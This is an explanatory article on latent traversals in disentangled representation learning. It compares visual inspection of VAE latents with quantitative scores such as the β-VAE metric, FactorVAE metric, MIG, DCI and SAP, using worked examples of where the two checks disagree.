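# Latent traversals as a visual check on learned representations, and how they compare with quantitative scores

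## How a latent traversal is made and what the scores measure

A latent traversal is a row of outputs from a generative model in which one coordinate of the model's internal code changes step by step while the others stay fixed. In a row of images, for example, a face may turn from left to right, or a square may grow. Researchers use these rows to find out what a coordinate stands for and whether it stands for only one thing.

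The technique belongs to research on disentangled representations. Researchers in this field call the properties that vary across a dataset, such as the position, size or colour of an object, factors of variation. There is no canonical definition of a disentangled representation, but *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) adopts a typical one from earlier work, in which a change in one coordinate corresponds to a change in one factor and hardly affects the others. In an entangled representation, coordinates mix several factors. A person can name the coordinates of a disentangled representation and discard the ones that do not matter for a given task.

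Researchers check for disentanglement by looking at traversals or by computing a supervised score, which requires a dataset whose factors they know exactly. According to *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the scores by Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), researchers inspected traversals visually before they used scores. The two checks can disagree about the same model, and much of the reason is how each one works.

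### Encoder, decoder and variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, called latent dimensions or latents, and the decoder turns the list back into an output of the same kind as the input. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 values, and a typical model in this literature compresses them into ten latents. Training rewards outputs that match the inputs, so the latents come to hold the information that matters most for reconstructing the image.

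A variational autoencoder (VAE) makes the code noisy. For each latent the encoder gives a mean and a variance instead of a single number, and during training the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. The training objective has two parts. One measures how well the output matches the input. The other is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a fixed target, the standard normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For one latent with mean μ and variance σ² the penalty, in units called nats, is

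½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

This formula explains why some latents become inactive. The penalty on a latent is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and if the encoder outputs those values for every image, the latent carries no information about the image. A latent that does carry information adds to the penalty, so it stays in use only if it improves reconstruction enough to outweigh that increase. Otherwise, the decoder receives only noise through the latent and learns to ignore it, so its traversal shows the same picture at every step.

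The code repository *disentangled vae*, a public replication of two DeepMind papers, lists the variance of each of ten latents after training on simple shapes. Five lie between 0.90 and 0.95, and the other five between 0.0002 and 0.0038. By the formula, a variance of 0.92 on its own adds less than 0.002 nats to the penalty, while a variance of 0.0004 adds about 3.4. Nearly the whole penalty therefore comes from the five low-variance latents. The repository's author traversed all ten from −3 to 3 and labelled only those five, as horizontal position, vertical position, rotation, "Rotation?" and "Scale?". The question marks are the author's own and reflect the uncertainty typical of judging traversals by eye.

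The best-known variant multiplies the penalty by a constant β. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, showed that values of β above 1 often give more disentangled latents than the ordinary VAE, which has β = 1. The useful value depends on the data, and they used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. Higher values make reconstructions blurrier, and the model may drop factors that alter only a few pixels. Kim and Mnih traced this to the penalty, which, averaged over the dataset, equals the sum of two terms: the amount of information the latents hold about the image, and the distance between the overall distribution of the latents and the standard normal. Weighting the second term more heavily pushes the latents towards independence, as intended, but β also weights the first and so removes detail.

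Several later models try to get the independence without the loss. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds a penalty on statistical dependence between latents and leaves the rest of the VAE objective alone. β-TCVAE (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, 2018) has an equivalent objective but estimates the dependence differently. DIP-VAE (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, 2017) penalises correlations between latents. None of these penalties makes the latents match the factors a person would name. Higgins and colleagues point out that older statistical methods also produce independent coordinates, which generally fail to match the factors behind the data.

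### The procedure

Given a trained VAE, a traversal takes four steps.

1. Encode a starting image. The encoder gives a mean for each latent, and the researcher keeps the means and drops the variances. With ten latents the result is ten numbers, say 0.4, −1.2, 0.9 and so on.
2. Choose a latent, a range and a number of steps: for example the third latent, from −3 to 3, in seven steps.
3. Put −3 in the place of 0.9, leave the other nine numbers alone, and decode. Do the same with −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.
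4. Lay the seven images side by side. Repeat for the other latents, and then for other starting images.

Two layouts are common. Higgins and colleagues gave each latent its own block, with one row per starting image, which makes it easy to see whether a latent has the same effect on every image. Kim and Mnih gave each latent one row and put the original image and its unaltered reconstruction above the rows. This helps because a VAE's output is imperfect even before any latent is changed. If the reconstruction already lacks a chair's legs, changing the latent did not cause their absence from the traversal.

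Two papers shaped the convention. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. Each row of images started from a different random draw, and one code varied from left to right while the other codes and the noise stayed fixed. On handwritten digits, one code changed the slant from left to right and another made the digits wider. The paper credited an earlier model, DC-IGN, with the same method of evaluation. Higgins and colleagues then used traversals to compare β-VAE with the ordinary VAE, InfoGAN and DC-IGN. For the VAE-based models, they started from encoded images instead of the random draws used for InfoGAN. They also recommended using traversals to choose β when a dataset has no labels. On their own dataset of shapes, the values of β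 that looked best closely matched those that scored best.

Researchers still use traversals because they work without labels. Kim and Mnih criticised them as too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms, but conceded that they were the only viable option at the time for datasets without known factors. Labels are expensive in medical imaging, and a tutorial for that field, *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022), also lists traversals among the methods of evaluation and notes that they need no ground truth.

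A reader of a traversal looks first for a single visible change along each row. In the β-VAE paper's comparison, the ordinary VAE's latent for turning a celebrity's head also changed the emotion, the gender and the presence of glasses, while β-VAE had a latent that turned the head and changed little else. The change should also be the same from every starting image. Chen and colleagues, in the β-TCVAE paper, reported that β-VAE had a latent for the style of a chair's legs but that its effect did not seem consistent across chairs, which a traversal from only one chair could not have revealed. The reader also checks across rows whether two latents make the same change and whether some factor that plainly varies in the data appears in no row.

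### Settings that change the picture

Every setting in the second step affects what the traversal shows, and the range has the most influence. A range of −3 to 3 covers three standard deviations either side of the target distribution's mean, so it would include 99.7 per cent of a latent's values if they followed the target exactly. In practice they may not, and Kim and Mnih plotted the values of a FactorVAE's latents and found distributions clearly different from the standard normal. A fixed range can therefore extend beyond the values that any image in the dataset produces for one latent, and leave out values that some images produce for another.

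The alternative is to take the range from the data, by encoding a large sample of images and varying each latent from, say, the 1st to the 99th percentile of its means. Each latent then moves only through values that real images produce. But the rows no longer share a scale, and an inactive latent, whose means all lie near zero, gets a range so narrow that its row would look flat even if the decoder reacted strongly to larger values. The pictures can also still be unrealistic, because a value within one latent's usual range can be unusual in combination with the values of the others. Higgins and colleagues got an armchair on the round base of an office chair, an object that their dataset did not contain.

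Some researchers deliberately go beyond the usual range. In the InfoGAN paper, Chen and colleagues trained with codes between −1 and 1 and plotted from −2 to 2 to test whether rotation and width would extend beyond anything in training, and found that they did. The β-TCVAE paper goes as far as six standard deviations on celebrity faces. At that distance, β-VAE had difficulty rendering complete baldness or a narrow face, and its latent for gender also changed irrelevant features such as the width of the face, while β-TCVAE did better. This is a harsher test than a range of ±2, but a standard normal variable lands beyond six standard deviations only about twice in a billion draws, so the test concerns extrapolation much more than the images in the dataset. Decoding can also fail inside the normal range. Kim and Mnih tested a stabilised version of InfoGAN and found positions at which the output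 was blank.

A range can also be one-sided. Chen and colleagues showed only half of some rows because, they said, certain attributes appear in only one direction of a latent. Their appendix labels one of these traversals "Mustache (shared with Glasses)" and another "Glasses (shared with Mustache)". Apparently a single latent adds a moustache in one direction and glasses in the other, so each half shows only one of the two changes that the full row would show.

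The number of steps matters most for factors that repeat. A square looks the same after every quarter turn, so if the steps in a row are a quarter turn apart, the square will appear not to move even though the latent controls rotation. Adding steps fixes this and takes little compute, since each step needs only one pass through the decoder.

Using more starting images takes more work, because a person has to look at the results. Kim and Mnih argued that a reliable comparison of algorithms would need traversals from many starting images, at several points in training and for many random seeds (the numbers that set a model's initial weights). *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a large comparison of training methods, used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for every method on every dataset. With ten latents per model, that makes 3,000 rows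 for one method on one dataset, from one starting image. Published figures therefore show a selection, often from the model with the best score. Kim and Mnih's own results on coloured 3D scenes show the risk of relying on a selection. In the best case, traversals from both of their methods captured the factors of variation, but traversals across many random seeds revealed that both methods had trouble separating shape from scale.

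Papers differ in how they show inactive latents, whose rows look flat. Kim and Mnih sorted their rows by KL divergence, which puts the flat ones at the bottom. Others leave the flat rows out, which makes the figure easier to read, but a reader then cannot tell whether the model used six latents out of ten or six out of six. To notice that a factor is missing, the reader has to compare the visible changes with the list of known factors. Figures that show only some of the active latents have the same problem. In the β-TCVAE paper, for example, the main figure on faces shows 4 of the 15 attributes the paper identifies.

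### Three datasets with known factors

Supervised scores need images with exact labels for every factor, which a computer can supply if it draws the images. Higgins and colleagues made the most used dataset, now called dSprites, this way. Its 737,280 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, show a white shape on a black background in every combination of 3 shapes (square, oval and heart), 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions.

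Shape in dSprites has three separate values, so a latent that varies continuously represents it poorly. Kim and Mnih found that neither β-VAE nor FactorVAE captured it robustly. The β-TCVAE paper treated shape as noise and scored its models on the other four factors, so a score "on dSprites" can refer to different tasks. In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, Vemishetty and Arora (2025) trained VAEs on a successor to dSprites with 1.4 million images of 256 by 256 pixels. They replaced the heart and the oval, partly because the orientation of a heart is hard to describe in words, and they complained of noise in the outlines of the original shapes.

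The 3D Shapes dataset contains colour images of a single object in a simple three-dimensional room. The factors are 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 orientations and 10 colours each for the floor, the wall and the object, which together make 480,000 images. The colours suit traversals well because a change in wall colour is easy to see.

MPI3D contains photographs of a real robot arm holding an object, along with computer-generated versions of the same scenes. The object takes up little of each picture. In the reconstructions in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, its shape was sometimes hard to distinguish, while the other factors were clear. Shape is also hard to see in a traversal, because a latent that changes it alters only a few blurred pixels.

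### What MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP measure

The three scores that recur in comparisons with traversals share a first step. The researcher encodes some thousands of labelled images and fills in a table with one row per factor and one column per latent, where each entry states how strongly that latent is related to that factor. The scores differ in how they measure the relation and in how they turn the table into one number. (Two other scores, the β-VAE metric and the FactorVAE metric, instead report how accurately a simple classifier can name the factor that a batch of images has in common.)

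The Mutual Information Gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced together with β-TCVAE, fills the table with mutual information: the amount by which uncertainty about a factor falls once the value of the latent is known. For each factor it takes the difference between the best latent and the second best, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is the total uncertainty there was to remove. The score is the average over all K factors:

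MIG = (1/K) × Σ (I_best − I_second) / H.

A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the most informative latent carries 1.6 bits about the factor and the second most informative carries 0.2, the mutual information gap is (1.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.7. If the second latent also carried 1.6 bits, the gap would be zero, even though both latents encoded the factor well.

The subtraction penalises duplication, as in the last example, and tests axis alignment, which means that each factor lies along a single latent rather than along a diagonal direction between latents. Suppose that one latent holds the sum of horizontal and vertical position and another holds the difference. Together they determine both positions, but the two latents are about equally informative about each position, so the gap nearly vanishes. A traversal of either latent would show the object sliding diagonally.

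Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP), from Kumar and colleagues, has the same structure but uses prediction in place of information. For each factor and each latent, the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the factor from that latent alone and records R², the share of the variation it explains. If the factor is categorical, the researcher uses a classifier instead. SAP is the difference between the scores of the two most predictive latents, averaged over the factors. If the best latent for a factor has an R² of 0.8 and the second best has 0.1, the difference for that factor is 0.7. Kumar and colleagues proposed SAP because they found that it matched the disentanglement visible in the decoder's output better than existing scores did, so agreement with traversals was part of its purpose.

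DCI disentanglement, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), is calculated from the table column by column. A model such as a random forest learns to predict each factor from all the latents, and the table records how important each latent was to each prediction. Each latent's importances are rescaled to add up to 1, and its score is 1 minus their entropy, with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of factors. With four factors, a latent that matters for only one factor scores 1. A latent split evenly between two factors scores 0.5, one split 90 to 10 scores about 0.77, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0. The final score is an average weighted by each latent's total importance, so inactive latents hardly affect it.

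MIG and SAP measure whether each factor is captured by a single latent, a property that Eastwood and Williams call completeness. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) classifies both scores as measures of this property. DCI disentanglement instead measures whether each latent captures a single factor, which is also what a viewer judges in a row of a traversal.

MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP can differ widely for the same representation. In an artificial example, position and size each take the values 0 to 3 independently, and a single latent equals four times the position plus the size, while all other latents are inactive. The latent determines both factors completely, so each has a gap of 2 bits out of 2 and MIG is a perfect 1. Each factor relies on the latent equally, so with these two factors DCI disentanglement is 0. A straight line recovers position well (R² of 0.94) and size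 badly (0.06), so SAP is 0.5. A traversal would show that the latent is not disentangled, because the object would grow through four sizes, jump to the next position and grow again.

Rotation produces the opposite pattern. The β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites used two latents for rotation, which seemed to encode the cosine and sine of the angle. Carbonneau and colleagues scored an idealised code of this kind, which represented four angles by a cosine and a sine each. DCI disentanglement, computed with a random forest, was 1.0 because each latent encoded only one angle. MIG was 0.0 because the cosine and sine are equally informative about the angle. SAP was 0.6 because, over a full turn, a linear regression explains 61 per cent of the variation in the angle from its sine and none from its cosine. With two identical copies of each angle in place of its cosine and sine,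 SAP also fell to 0.0.

Papers can also compute a score of the same name in different ways. The original MIG samples from the encoder's distribution and uses the whole dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* computes MIG from the encoder's means for 10,000 images and sorts each latent's values into 20 bins. It computes DCI with gradient-boosted trees and SAP with a linear classifier. Such choices can change the result. Carbonneau and colleagues computed DCI on a code of pure noise and still got more than 0.3 when the predictor was a lasso regression, a linear method that sets many weights to zero. They also trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them by each score. Many of the rankings agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated.

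### Scores depend on the encoder, traversals on the decoder

Despite these differences, MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP are all calculated from the true factors of a set of images and the encoder's latents for those images. None of them uses the decoder, so a researcher could delete it after training and still get the same scores.

In a traversal, the encoder produces one code for each starting image. The decoder then generates every picture in the row, often from latent values that the encoder never produced for any image. InfoGAN's traversals, however, did not use an encoder.

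Training makes the decoder match the encoder, because it has to rebuild each image from the encoder's output. But this holds only near the codes of the training images, and a traversal soon leaves them. For the β-VAE with β = 4 on dSprites, Higgins and colleagues published a figure that covers both networks. The upper part plots the encoder's mean for each latent against the position, size and rotation of the shape in the input, and the lower part shows the traversals. The two parts agree. Two latents responded to position and moved the shape when varied, one responded to size and changed it, and two responded to rotation and rotated the shape. Most papers print only the traversals and a score, which don't show whether the encoder and the decoder use a latent in the same way. Later work tests this with a program.

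## Perfect scores for models that missed a factor

In an early example, Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE on dSprites, and it scored 100 per cent on the β-VAE metric, which was then in common use. The score covered horizontal position, vertical position, size and orientation, but not shape. Traversals showed that the model used only three latents, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and size. None of them rotated the object, so the model had ignored orientation.

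### How the β-VAE metric works

The metric measures how well a simple classifier can tell, from the latents alone, which factor a set of image pairs has in common.

1. Choose one of the K factors at random, say horizontal position.
2. Generate two images with the same value of that factor and random values of all the others.
3. Encode both images, keep the means, and take the absolute difference between them in each latent.
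4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for L pairs and average the differences. This gives one number per latent, and together these numbers form one training example, labelled with the factor from step 1.
5. Make thousands of examples, train a linear classifier to predict the label, and report its accuracy on new examples.

If a latent encodes only horizontal position, its average difference is zero whenever horizontal position is the fixed factor. The classifier learns to associate a zero in that latent with horizontal position.

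To see what went wrong with the three-latent model, suppose that each latent follows its own factor exactly, and rescale the latents so that the average difference is 1 when that factor varies. The four factors then produce these examples:

| Fixed factor | Horizontal latent | Vertical latent | Size latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical position | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Size | 1 | 1 | 0 |
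| Orientation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With orientation fixed, all three latents vary because their own factors vary. No latent encodes orientation, but the orientation row is the only one without a zero, so the classifier can identify orientation by the missing zero.

A linear classifier can do this. It computes a weighted sum for each factor and picks the factor with the highest sum. Let the sum for each learnt factor be minus the difference in its latent, and let the sum for orientation be a constant −0.5. With orientation fixed, the other three sums are all −1, so the classifier picks orientation. With horizontal position fixed, the sum for horizontal position is 0, which is higher than −0.5, so the classifier picks horizontal position.

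Real averages scatter only slightly around 1. For a factor with evenly spread values, the difference within a single pair has a standard deviation of about 0.7 on this scale. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* averaged 64 pairs, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.09. An average would have to fall more than five standard deviations to cross the 0.5 threshold, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake.

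A model can miss only one factor and still score 100 per cent. If it misses two, both produce a row of ones and the classifier has to guess between them. With m of K factors missing, the highest possible accuracy is (K − m + 1)/K. If Kim and Mnih had included shape, and the model had missed that too, it could have scored at most 80 per cent.

### Why the FactorVAE metric does not have this fault

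Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE metric to remove this problem. It also holds one factor constant at a time, but gives the classifier much less information.

1. Discard the inactive latents, and measure the standard deviation of each remaining latent over the dataset.
2. Fix one factor and generate a batch of images (100 in the original) in which the other factors vary at random.
3. Encode the batch, divide each latent by its standard deviation, and compute its variance within the batch.
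4. Record which latent varies least, together with the fixed factor. This counts as one vote.
5. After 800 votes, assign to each latent the factor for which it has the most votes. The score is the accuracy with which these assignments predict the fixed factor.

For the three-latent model, each factor accounts for about 200 of the 800 votes. The horizontal latent varies least whenever horizontal position is fixed, so it gets about 200 votes for that factor, and the other two latents do the same for theirs. When orientation is fixed, all three latents vary and chance determines which varies least, so each gets about 67 of the orientation votes. Each latent is still matched to its own factor, so every orientation vote counts as an error and the score is 75 per cent.

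The classifier in the FactorVAE metric receives only the index of one latent. With three active latents there are three possible indices, so it can identify at most three factors. The β-VAE metric's classifier receives the differences for all three latents, so it can also identify the fourth factor, from the combination that doesn't match any of the other three.

Discarding the inactive latents is essential. Suppose the model had ten latents and the seven inactive ones were kept. Dividing an inactive latent's tiny fluctuations by its tiny standard deviation gives it a variance of about 1, like any other latent. If those fluctuations were unrelated to the factors, one of the inactive latents would vary least in roughly seven out of ten batches with orientation fixed. The majority vote would then assign the inactive latents to orientation, and the score would rise above 90 per cent. The *Sober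 Look* study discards latents whose variance is below 0.05.

The FactorVAE metric was also faster, taking a few seconds per evaluation. Kim and Mnih needed about 30 minutes on a graphics processor for one evaluation of the β-VAE metric, and its value kept rising as they trained the classifier longer. The FactorVAE metric required no such training. Across their models, the rank correlation between the two metrics was only 0.44.

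A model can get a high FactorVAE score even when its latents mix factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* gives an example with three factors and three latents, where each latent is a weighted sum of all three factors. The first latent has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Fixing the first factor lowers this latent's variance by 38 per cent and that of the other two by about 24 per cent, so the first latent always varies least and is correctly labelled with the first factor. The same happens for the other two factors, so the score is a perfect 1. A traversal would reveal the mixing. If a decoder inverted this code exactly, raising the first latent alone would raise the first factor and lower each of the others by 40 per cent as much.

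### Two hundred models and two metrics

In the β-TCVAE paper, Chen and colleagues looked systematically for disagreements between the β-VAE metric and their own MIG. They trained 200 β-VAEs with different values of β and different initial weights, and ranked them by each metric. The two metrics mostly agreed on the best models, but among lower-ranked models MIG fell quickly while the β-VAE metric stayed high.

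They then picked out the models that ranked much higher by the β-VAE metric than by MIG. The most extreme one outscored 75 per cent of the models on the β-VAE metric but only 26 per cent on MIG. Plots of its latents against the true factors showed that only size had a latent of its own. Horizontal and vertical position were mixed across latents, and two latents encoded rotation. In the traversals of those two latents, the object turned in opposite directions, so one row looked like the mirror image of the other. Many models with similar pairs of scores behaved the same way.

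The β-VAE metric does not penalise the duplicate. With rotation fixed, both rotation latents have a difference of zero, which the classifier can recognise as easily as a single zero. The FactorVAE metric would not penalise it either, because the majority vote would assign either latent to rotation, whichever varied least. MIG does penalise it, because it subtracts the second latent's mutual information with rotation from the first's, and the gap almost disappears.

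Latents that mix the two positions can also get a perfect score. For example, if the axes are turned by 30 degrees, one latent equals 0.87 times the horizontal position plus 0.5 times the vertical, and the other equals 0.87 times the vertical minus 0.5 times the horizontal. When horizontal position is fixed, only vertical position contributes to the differences in the two latents, which are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.87. When vertical position is fixed, the ratio is reversed. A linear classifier separates the two cases perfectly, although a traversal of either latent would move the object diagonally. The accuracy would drop only at 45 degrees, where the two ratios are equal.

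*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) tested the metrics on codes built by hand rather than learned by a model. A rotated code scored 0.96 on the β-VAE metric, 0.34 on the FactorVAE metric and 0.17 on MIG. Three other codes that failed the paper's definition of disentanglement got a perfect 1.00 on the β-VAE metric, and one of those also got 1.00 on the FactorVAE metric. The FactorVAE metric also gave only 0.33 to a redundant code that met the definition, the same score as a constant code that carried no information.

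Chen and colleagues presented their comparison as evidence that MIG is the better measure. The mixed positions are good evidence for this, since they are clearly a fault under any common definition of disentanglement. Whether the mirrored latents are a fault depends on the definition. Each of their traversals shows only rotation, which satisfies the definition that Kim and Mnih adopted, but the pair violates Chen and colleagues' additional requirement of one latent per factor. Chen and colleagues also searched only for models with a high β-VAE score and a low MIG, so they could not have found any that MIG overrated.

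They found another weakness in both classifier-based metrics. The scores depend heavily on L, the number of pairs or images in each example. In a test on 20 ordinary VAEs, a larger L raised the β-VAE score, narrowed the gaps between models and changed their ranking. The calculation for the three-latent model suggests that averaging over more pairs removes noise, so the classifier can detect smaller differences between the factors, including those that remain in an entangled code.

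### Near-perfect scores in a 2021 reproduction

In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) repeated the original β-VAE experiments and compared the scores with what they saw. On dSprites, they used four random seeds for each value of β. With β = 4 and shape left out, the median score on the β-VAE metric was 95 per cent. Higgins and colleagues had reported 99 per cent after discarding the worst half of their runs. With shape included, the median fell to 77 per cent. A convolutional version of the model, which is better suited to images, often scored close to 100 per cent on four factors.

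They then set traversals from their own two types of model beside the ones that Higgins and colleagues had published. All three models had almost perfect scores. By eye, only about two of the five latents were learnt well, and even those might have been entangled. ("Five latents" apparently means the five factors, as the models had ten latents.)

The fault found by Kim and Mnih can explain only part of the gap, although Fil and colleagues suggested that it could account for it. With four factors in the calculation, a model that left out two could score at most 75 per cent. A near-perfect score therefore means that the encoder captured at least three, so some of what looked badly learnt must have been present, but mixed or in a form that the decoder did not show clearly.

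The visual judgement was informal, based on a few example traversals with no stated rule for when a latent counts as well learnt. Other results in the paper support its conclusion and do not depend on visual judgement. Principal component analysis, a classical method that can only form weighted sums of pixels, had a median of 90 per cent on four factors, not far below the β-VAE. Raising L from 16 to 256 improved the average scores, most of all for the classical methods, and made β-VAEs with different settings harder to tell apart.

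### The case against traversals

Kim and Mnih used a traversal to find that orientation was missing, although in the same paper they called traversals too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms. They acknowledged that traversals can be a useful sign that a model has failed to disentangle.

This last point explains how one figure could discredit a perfect score. Showing that a model lacks a factor takes about ten rows and little judgement. The viewer only has to notice that the object never turns, and two viewers would be unlikely to disagree. To show that a training method works, or works better than another, a researcher needs many models and has to grade partial successes, such as a latent that mostly changes size but also alters the shape a little. A typical grade is "about two out of five", so the objections about time and subjectivity are serious in this case.

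A small selection of traversals can also mislead. Kim and Mnih retrained InfoGAN on handwritten digits and plotted traversals from five randomly chosen runs. The results were inconsistent, and the digit itself changed along codes that should have controlled only slant and width. The figure in the InfoGAN paper may have accurately shown one good run. Traversals again revealed the problem, this time because they came from several random seeds.

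The two checks therefore work best together. A score can rank hundreds of models in minutes, and a person can then look at a few of them, especially those with the highest scores and those on which two scores disagree. Chen and colleagues used the gap between two rankings to decide which of 200 models to inspect.

### Which scores still overlook a missing factor

The weakness of the β-VAE metric has been known since 2018. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) repeats the warning and adds that the linear classifier can itself undo a mixture of factors. Only some of the other scores share this weakness. The table gives the highest score each definition allows for a model that encodes three independent factors perfectly and leaves out the rest.

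| Score | One of four factors missing | Two of five factors missing |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE metric | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| FactorVAE metric | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| MIG | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In MIG, a missing factor has a gap of zero and pulls down the average. DCI disentanglement averages over latents instead, and measures only whether each latent encodes a single factor. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proved that with independent factors and unlimited data, this score approaches 1 however many factors the encoder has dropped. No latent helps to predict a dropped factor, so that factor has almost no importance anywhere in the table and contributes almost nothing to the weighted average. In this respect DCI disentanglement is more lenient than the β-VAE metric, which does fall when a second factor is missing.

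Joshi and colleagues also ran simulations with artificial encoders, but they report the results inconsistently. In one caption, DCI disentanglement is perfect with nine of ten factors lost, but in another it declines steadily as factors disappear. A finite sample could produce a decline, because a predictor trained on an absent factor will assign some importance to latents by chance. The mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each latent with one factor and averages the correlations, stayed at 1.0 even with a single factor left. R², computed by predicting every factor from all the latents, fell in proportion to the number of factors lost, and would be about 0.75 for the three-latent model.

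Researchers still use these scores. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports the FactorVAE metric and DCI disentanglement, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports both, along with MIG. Using the FactorVAE metric with DCI disentanglement is safer than using DCI disentanglement alone, since a missing factor would lower the FactorVAE score. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend measuring each property separately, which would include a direct check, such as R², that the latents contain every factor.

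Several scores together can still be hard to interpret. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a variant of DIP-VAE had the best FactorVAE score on 3D Shapes, 0.996, and also the best DCI disentanglement. Its MIG was below 0.169, the highest value, which a β-VAE achieved. A FactorVAE score as high as 0.996 means that hardly any factor can be missing, so the low MIG must have another cause, such as several latents sharing the information about one factor.

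Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, measured how widely models spread information in this way. They matched each factor to a separate latent and tested how well that latent alone could identify the factor's value. They described this as quantifying what traversals aim to show. For β-TCVAE on 3D Shapes, the average accuracy was 20 per cent after a correction for guessing, while a neural network that read all the latents reached 99.9 per cent. The encoder had kept nearly all the information about the factors, but the single latents that a traversal varies contained very little of it.

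## Moving circles: a low score for a nearly linear latent space

A model can also spread the information about a factor over several latents in an orderly way. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs on images of a white circle that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. Some models mapped the positions into latent space almost without distortion but had a MIG near zero, lower than that of other models with a badly tangled latent space.

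### Two decoders and a grid of positions

The paper's main purpose was to test a new decoder, the spatial broadcast decoder. The usual decoder for images, a deconvolutional network, starts with a small array of features and enlarges it in steps to 64 by 64 pixels. Its filters receive no information about their position in the image, so the network has to infer positions from the borders inwards. The spatial broadcast decoder instead copies the latents to every pixel and appends that pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. To draw a circle, the network then has to do little more than check whether each pixel's coordinates are close enough to the position encoded in the latents.

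Watters and colleagues trained 15 ordinary VAEs with each decoder, all with ten latents. They made a plot in four steps to see how an encoder had arranged the positions.

1. Choose a regular grid of positions that spans the dataset, and draw the image for each.
2. Encode the images and keep the means.
3. Pick the two latents with the smallest average variance, which are the most informative ones.
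4. Plot each image as a point, with the values of those two latents as its coordinates.

If the encoder preserves the layout of the positions, the plot shows the original grid, perhaps rotated or reflected. Otherwise, the grid lines bend, cross or fold over one another.

The paper shows this plot for the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. The broadcast decoder produced a nearly perfect grid even in its lowest-scoring run, although in that run the grid was rotated relative to the latent axes. The deconvolutional decoder produced tangled grids.

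The plot needs images with known factors and can show only two factors at a time. It leaves out eight of the ten latents, so lines that cross in the plot may be far apart in a third latent. It also uses only the encoder, so unlike a traversal, it cannot show what the decoder does with a latent.

### How a rotation lowers MIG

The sum and difference of two positions, the earlier example of a code without axis alignment, amount to a rotation by 45 degrees. The effect of smaller angles is easy to calculate. Suppose that horizontal position x and vertical position y are independent and spread evenly over the same range, and that the encoder rotates them by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees:

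first latent = x cos θ + y sin θ

second latent = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The mutual information between a latent and x is the uncertainty about the latent minus the uncertainty that remains once x is known. Both latents have the same initial uncertainty. Once x is known, only the contribution of y is uncertain, and y has a weight of sin θ in the first latent and cos θ in the second. Halving the width of a uniform distribution removes one bit of uncertainty, so the first latent carries log₂(cos θ / sin θ) bits more about x than the second. By symmetry, the gap for y is the same size.

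If each position has 32 equally likely values, as in dSprites, its entropy is 5 bits. The table gives approximate results for latents read at about that resolution. The last column shows the circle's vertical drift as a share of its horizontal movement in a traversal of the first latent, assuming the decoder exactly inverts the encoder.

| Rotation | Gap in bits | MIG | Drift in a traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
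| 0° | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10° | 2.5 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 20° | 1.5 | 0.29 | 36% |
| 30° | 0.8 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 45° | 0.0 | 0.00 | 100% |

At a rotation of 45 degrees, each latent alone carries only about 0.7 of the 5 bits about x. A viewer who expects one factor per row would mistake the diagonal movement for entanglement, so the traversal is as misleading as the score. The viewer's judgment and the score differ at small angles. A rotation of 10 degrees halves MIG, but the circle still moves almost horizontally, and many viewers would accept that the row shows horizontal position.

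Yordan Hristov reproduced the effect in the blog post *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment*, using an ellipse in place of the circle. He trained ten β-VAEs with a broadcast decoder and β = 1. The square of positions consistently remained a square in latent space but was often rotated. In the example he traversed, each of the two informative latents changed both the horizontal and the vertical position. When he moved along the sides of the rotated square, each traversal changed only one of the two. The decoder had therefore kept the factors separate, and the ordinary traversals mixed them because they followed the latent axes.

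### Folds that MIG does not penalise

Watters and colleagues also found the opposite fault in MIG, which does not penalise a folded latent space if the folds line up with the axes of the factors. One of their deconvolutional models had a double fold of this kind.

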